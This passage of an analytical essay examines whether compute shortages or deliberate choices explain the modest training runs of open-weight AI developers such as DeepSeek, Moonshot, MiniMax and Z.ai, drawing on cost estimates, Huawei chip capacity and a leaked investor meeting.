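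Both Chinese shares are uncertain. Z.ai's documents cover only the compute it bought from outside suppliers, so the true share is lower if it also did research on its own machines. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, though this is too low because the budget still includes video research.

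Denain and Wu also used the shares to test the theory that companies behind the frontier can put more of their compute into final runs, because they learn from the leaders which methods work and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax's share fits the theory, but Z.ai was still spending about seven times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs, which doesn't. With only three companies and such wide margins of error, the comparison can't show whether the theory is right.

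### The price of matching Llama 3.1 405B

A larger run, using the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that went into Llama 3.1 405B, would cost about $100 million at the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges (about $2.12 per chip-hour and 23% utilisation). That is 2% of OpenAI's R&D compute budget for 2024, 46% of Z.ai's and 70% of MiniMax's. The cost would be $46 million under the most favourable assumptions and $213 million under the least favourable, which is more than MiniMax's entire budget.

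The assumed utilisation is well below the 38% to 43% that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B. Denain and Wu chose a lower figure because they assumed the Chinese companies used H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and slower connections between chips. The same training run therefore costs more on H800s.

So neither company could have matched Llama 3.1 405B without giving up much of its other research. On the same assumptions, a run the size of Kimi K2's would have cost about $8 million, and either company could have afforded several.

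Money had become a much weaker constraint for the leading Chinese developers by the summer of 2026. DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻 on the company's meeting with investors. Cunningham (2026) noted in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Moonshot's latest round had grown to $3.5 billion. A $100 million run would take about 3% of that round. Moonshot was also considering a $5 billion share listing in Hong Kong with Western banks' help. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* that US export controls had restricted China's access to chips but not to capital.

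### Chips available in China

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to identify the cooling units on each building and work out how much heat they could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. They then used Huawei's chip sales over time to estimate which chips the buildings held. They concluded the site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

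Even this much smaller site could train a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. At 30% utilisation, chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s would do the required 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days, or 41 days if the chip count is at the bottom of the interval. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about eight months, compared with about 17 days on Colossus 2 at the same utilisation.

But Horinger belongs to Huawei and probably serves many customers, so its capacity indicates what China's largest sites can do rather than how much compute DeepSeek or Moonshot can use. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow only to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

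Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it completed a large training run on Chinese chips, using more than 50,000 of them to train its LongCat 2.0 model. The model uses an average of 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, so Cunningham estimates its training compute at about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The run would have taken about 33 days on that many chips of the Ascend 910B class. The same cluster would need about four months to match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

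Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by much more in training than in inference, the work of running a finished model. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does as much training work as eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs or newer 950DTs, but only as much inference as three to five. Training requires all the chips to keep exchanging updates, and arithmetic speed matters more than it does in inference. Huawei is closer to Nvidia in how quickly a chip can read the model from memory, which matters more for inference.

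Huawei's chip supply is also unlikely to catch up with Nvidia's soon. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that sits beside their processors. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output of computing power would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot on their shortages

At a private meeting with investors in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the clearest statement by an open-weight developer that a lack of compute had limited its models. A transcript leaked in July. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, reported that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript, but the company did not respond to their questions.

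Liang said that DeepSeek wanted to scale up and lacked only the compute. Its models were as large as its resources allowed, and it had never come near the point where more scale stops helping. Any talk of having reached that point, he said, applied to Silicon Valley and not to China. He put the largest model in the world at about 800 billion active parameters and the largest Chinese ones at a few tens of billions. (Kimi K3, with 104 billion, came out two months later.)

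Liang thinks DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the world's largest even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. He estimated that the training alone would require 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips. The GB300 figure is plausible. Outside guesses about Claude Mythos 5 imply that training a model of that size takes 2.3 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 GB300s could do a run of about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in five days, so they would need 7 to 14 weeks for the larger run. The Huawei figure looks too low. If one GB300 does the training work of eight to ten Huawei chips, DeepSeek would need 400,000 to 500,000 Huawei chips.

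The claim about money is too strong for a single run on rented chips. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, that run would cost $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion, well within the $7.4 billion DeepSeek raised. The claim is more reasonable for a whole research programme, which would cost $3 billion to $12 billion if the final run took 10% to 20% of the R&D compute. Liang was also trying to raise money at the time, which gave him a reason to stress how much DeepSeek needed.

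Liang thought the shortage also affected research. 界面新闻 quotes him as saying that Chinese researchers get less practice than American ones because they have less compute for experiments. He added that the United States concentrates its resources in about three companies, while China spreads a smaller supply over many. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports Liang's estimate that the Chinese industry was 6 to 18 months behind, mainly because of limited computing power rather than a lack of talent.

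According to Cunningham, Liang also said that DeepSeek had received an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. If these were all 950DTs, a run matching Llama 3.1 405B would occupy them for about eight months. They could probably serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of its post-training, but then they wouldn't be free for such a run. DeepSeek also seems to reserve an undisclosed number of Nvidia chips for its most important training runs.

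Moonshot has said less. Two days after unveiling Kimi K3, it paused new subscriptions because demand had nearly exhausted its capacity. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) quotes the company as writing, "Our GPUs are feeling it." That statement was about serving users, but a company that lacks chips for paying customers has fewer to spare for training. Shen, not Moonshot, connected the shortage to export controls.

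Michael Kratsios, a White House official, gave a different account of Moonshot's supply. He said that the company had acquired servers with GB300s and had used more of these chips in Thailand, probably for training, in breach of US export rules. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reported that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had responded to requests for comment, but Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation. Kratsios did not say how many chips Moonshot had used, so even if he was right, the accusation doesn't show that the company had enough.

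### Reasons to choose a smaller run

A smaller model is cheaper to run. Generating a token takes about 810 billion operations with Llama 3.1 405B and 65 billion with Kimi K2. This saving of more than 90% applies to every token, so for a popular model it can add up to more than anything saved in training.

Open-weight developers have an extra reason to care about this cost, because anyone can host their models and compete with them on price. Liang said that DeepSeek sets prices at which its equipment pays for itself in ten months. He argued that other hosts can't make a profit at those prices because their costs are higher. A less efficient model would make DeepSeek easier to undercut or force it to accept lower profits.

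Smaller runs also leave more compute for research. A developer with $100 million could pay for one training run with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's, or about a dozen with as much as Kimi K2's. If it isn't sure which design or data will work best, it may learn more from the dozen smaller runs.

Distillation further reduces the need for a large run. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude. Training a model with Kimi K2's active parameters on that many tokens would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of K2's pre-training compute. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less compute, but doubts that this is enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage, partly because a developer still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to train strong reasoning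 models.

Epoch AI is more sceptical of the other ways to make up for a lack of compute. A shortage of compute pushes developers to try risky, efficient designs, but companies with more compute can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Those companies can also copy published improvements, and open-weight models are especially easy to learn from. If better methods help both sides equally, a company with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage.

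A very large run may also have offered less benefit than one would expect from the budgets. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, observed in mid-2026 that the closed laboratories' larger budgets had not widened their lead in capability.

Some developers kept their largest models closed. Meta moved towards closed releases after abandoning Behemoth. Shortly before Epoch AI's essay came out, it said it would "eventually" offer open versions of its next models. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while publishing most of the others. The training-compute record for open-weight models can therefore stay unchanged even when companies that publish weights are training larger models.

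### How far each explanation fits

A shortage of chips can't explain the small American releases. OpenAI could have paid for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's with about 2% of its 2024 R&D compute budget, but its open-weight gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token. Meta had enough chips to train most of Behemoth. On Cunningham's figures, Reflection, a much smaller company, used 10,500 GB300s for Beam's reinforcement learning, enough to match Llama 3.1 405B's pre-training compute in between five and six weeks.

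Choice alone does not explain DeepSeek's smaller runs either, since its founder said that it would train larger models if it could. Moonshot's behaviour also suggests that its chip supply is holding it back. It more than tripled the active parameters from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, and Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that the company was planning a significantly larger successor and looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the line that includes the GB300. A developer satisfied with small runs would have had less reason to scale up its models or seek more chips.

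But the shortage did not determine the size of every Chinese run. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 took less compute to train than Falcon-180B, which was trained on at most 4,096 A100s in 2023. Their developers could probably have done somewhat larger runs by using their chips for longer or doing fewer experiments. They preferred to use the compute elsewhere, and a company with less compute gives up more by putting a large share of it into one run.

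Sparse designs are partly a response to the same pressure. Meituan's chips had less memory than an H800, and the company said memory was the main bottleneck in training LongCat 2.0. Meituan used a design that examines less of the preceding text at each step, and split the work across the chips in six ways. Liang said DeepSeek pursued low cost partly so that ordinary people could afford its models and partly out of necessity, because greater efficiency would let it train a larger model with the same limited compute.

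### What a company's total compute reveals about its largest run

A company's total compute limits the size of its largest run, but that run usually uses far less. Anthropic is an example. Ten times the combined R&D compute spending of MiniMax and Z.ai would be about $3.6 billion, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $260 million on Denain and Wu's assumptions. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that. The two amounts aren't strictly comparable, since they cover different periods and Epoch AI's tenfold comparison was not limited to R&D. Even so, they show that a company can have ten times a rival's budget without training a model ten times as large.

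The shares that Denain and Wu found narrow the limit somewhat. If final runs take 10% to 20% of R&D compute, the largest one takes less, because the share covers every model released in the period. But these are shares of spending, and research tends to use chips less efficiently than a final run does. If a final run takes 10% of the spending and research uses chips half as efficiently, the final run accounts for about 18% of the operations. A company could also put much more than the usual share into one exceptional run, and outsiders could not tell from its total budget.

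The share OpenAI spent on final runs can't be used to check the training-compute estimates for its models either, because Epoch AI calculated the share partly from those estimates, including the one for GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 took more compute than estimated, the share was higher too.
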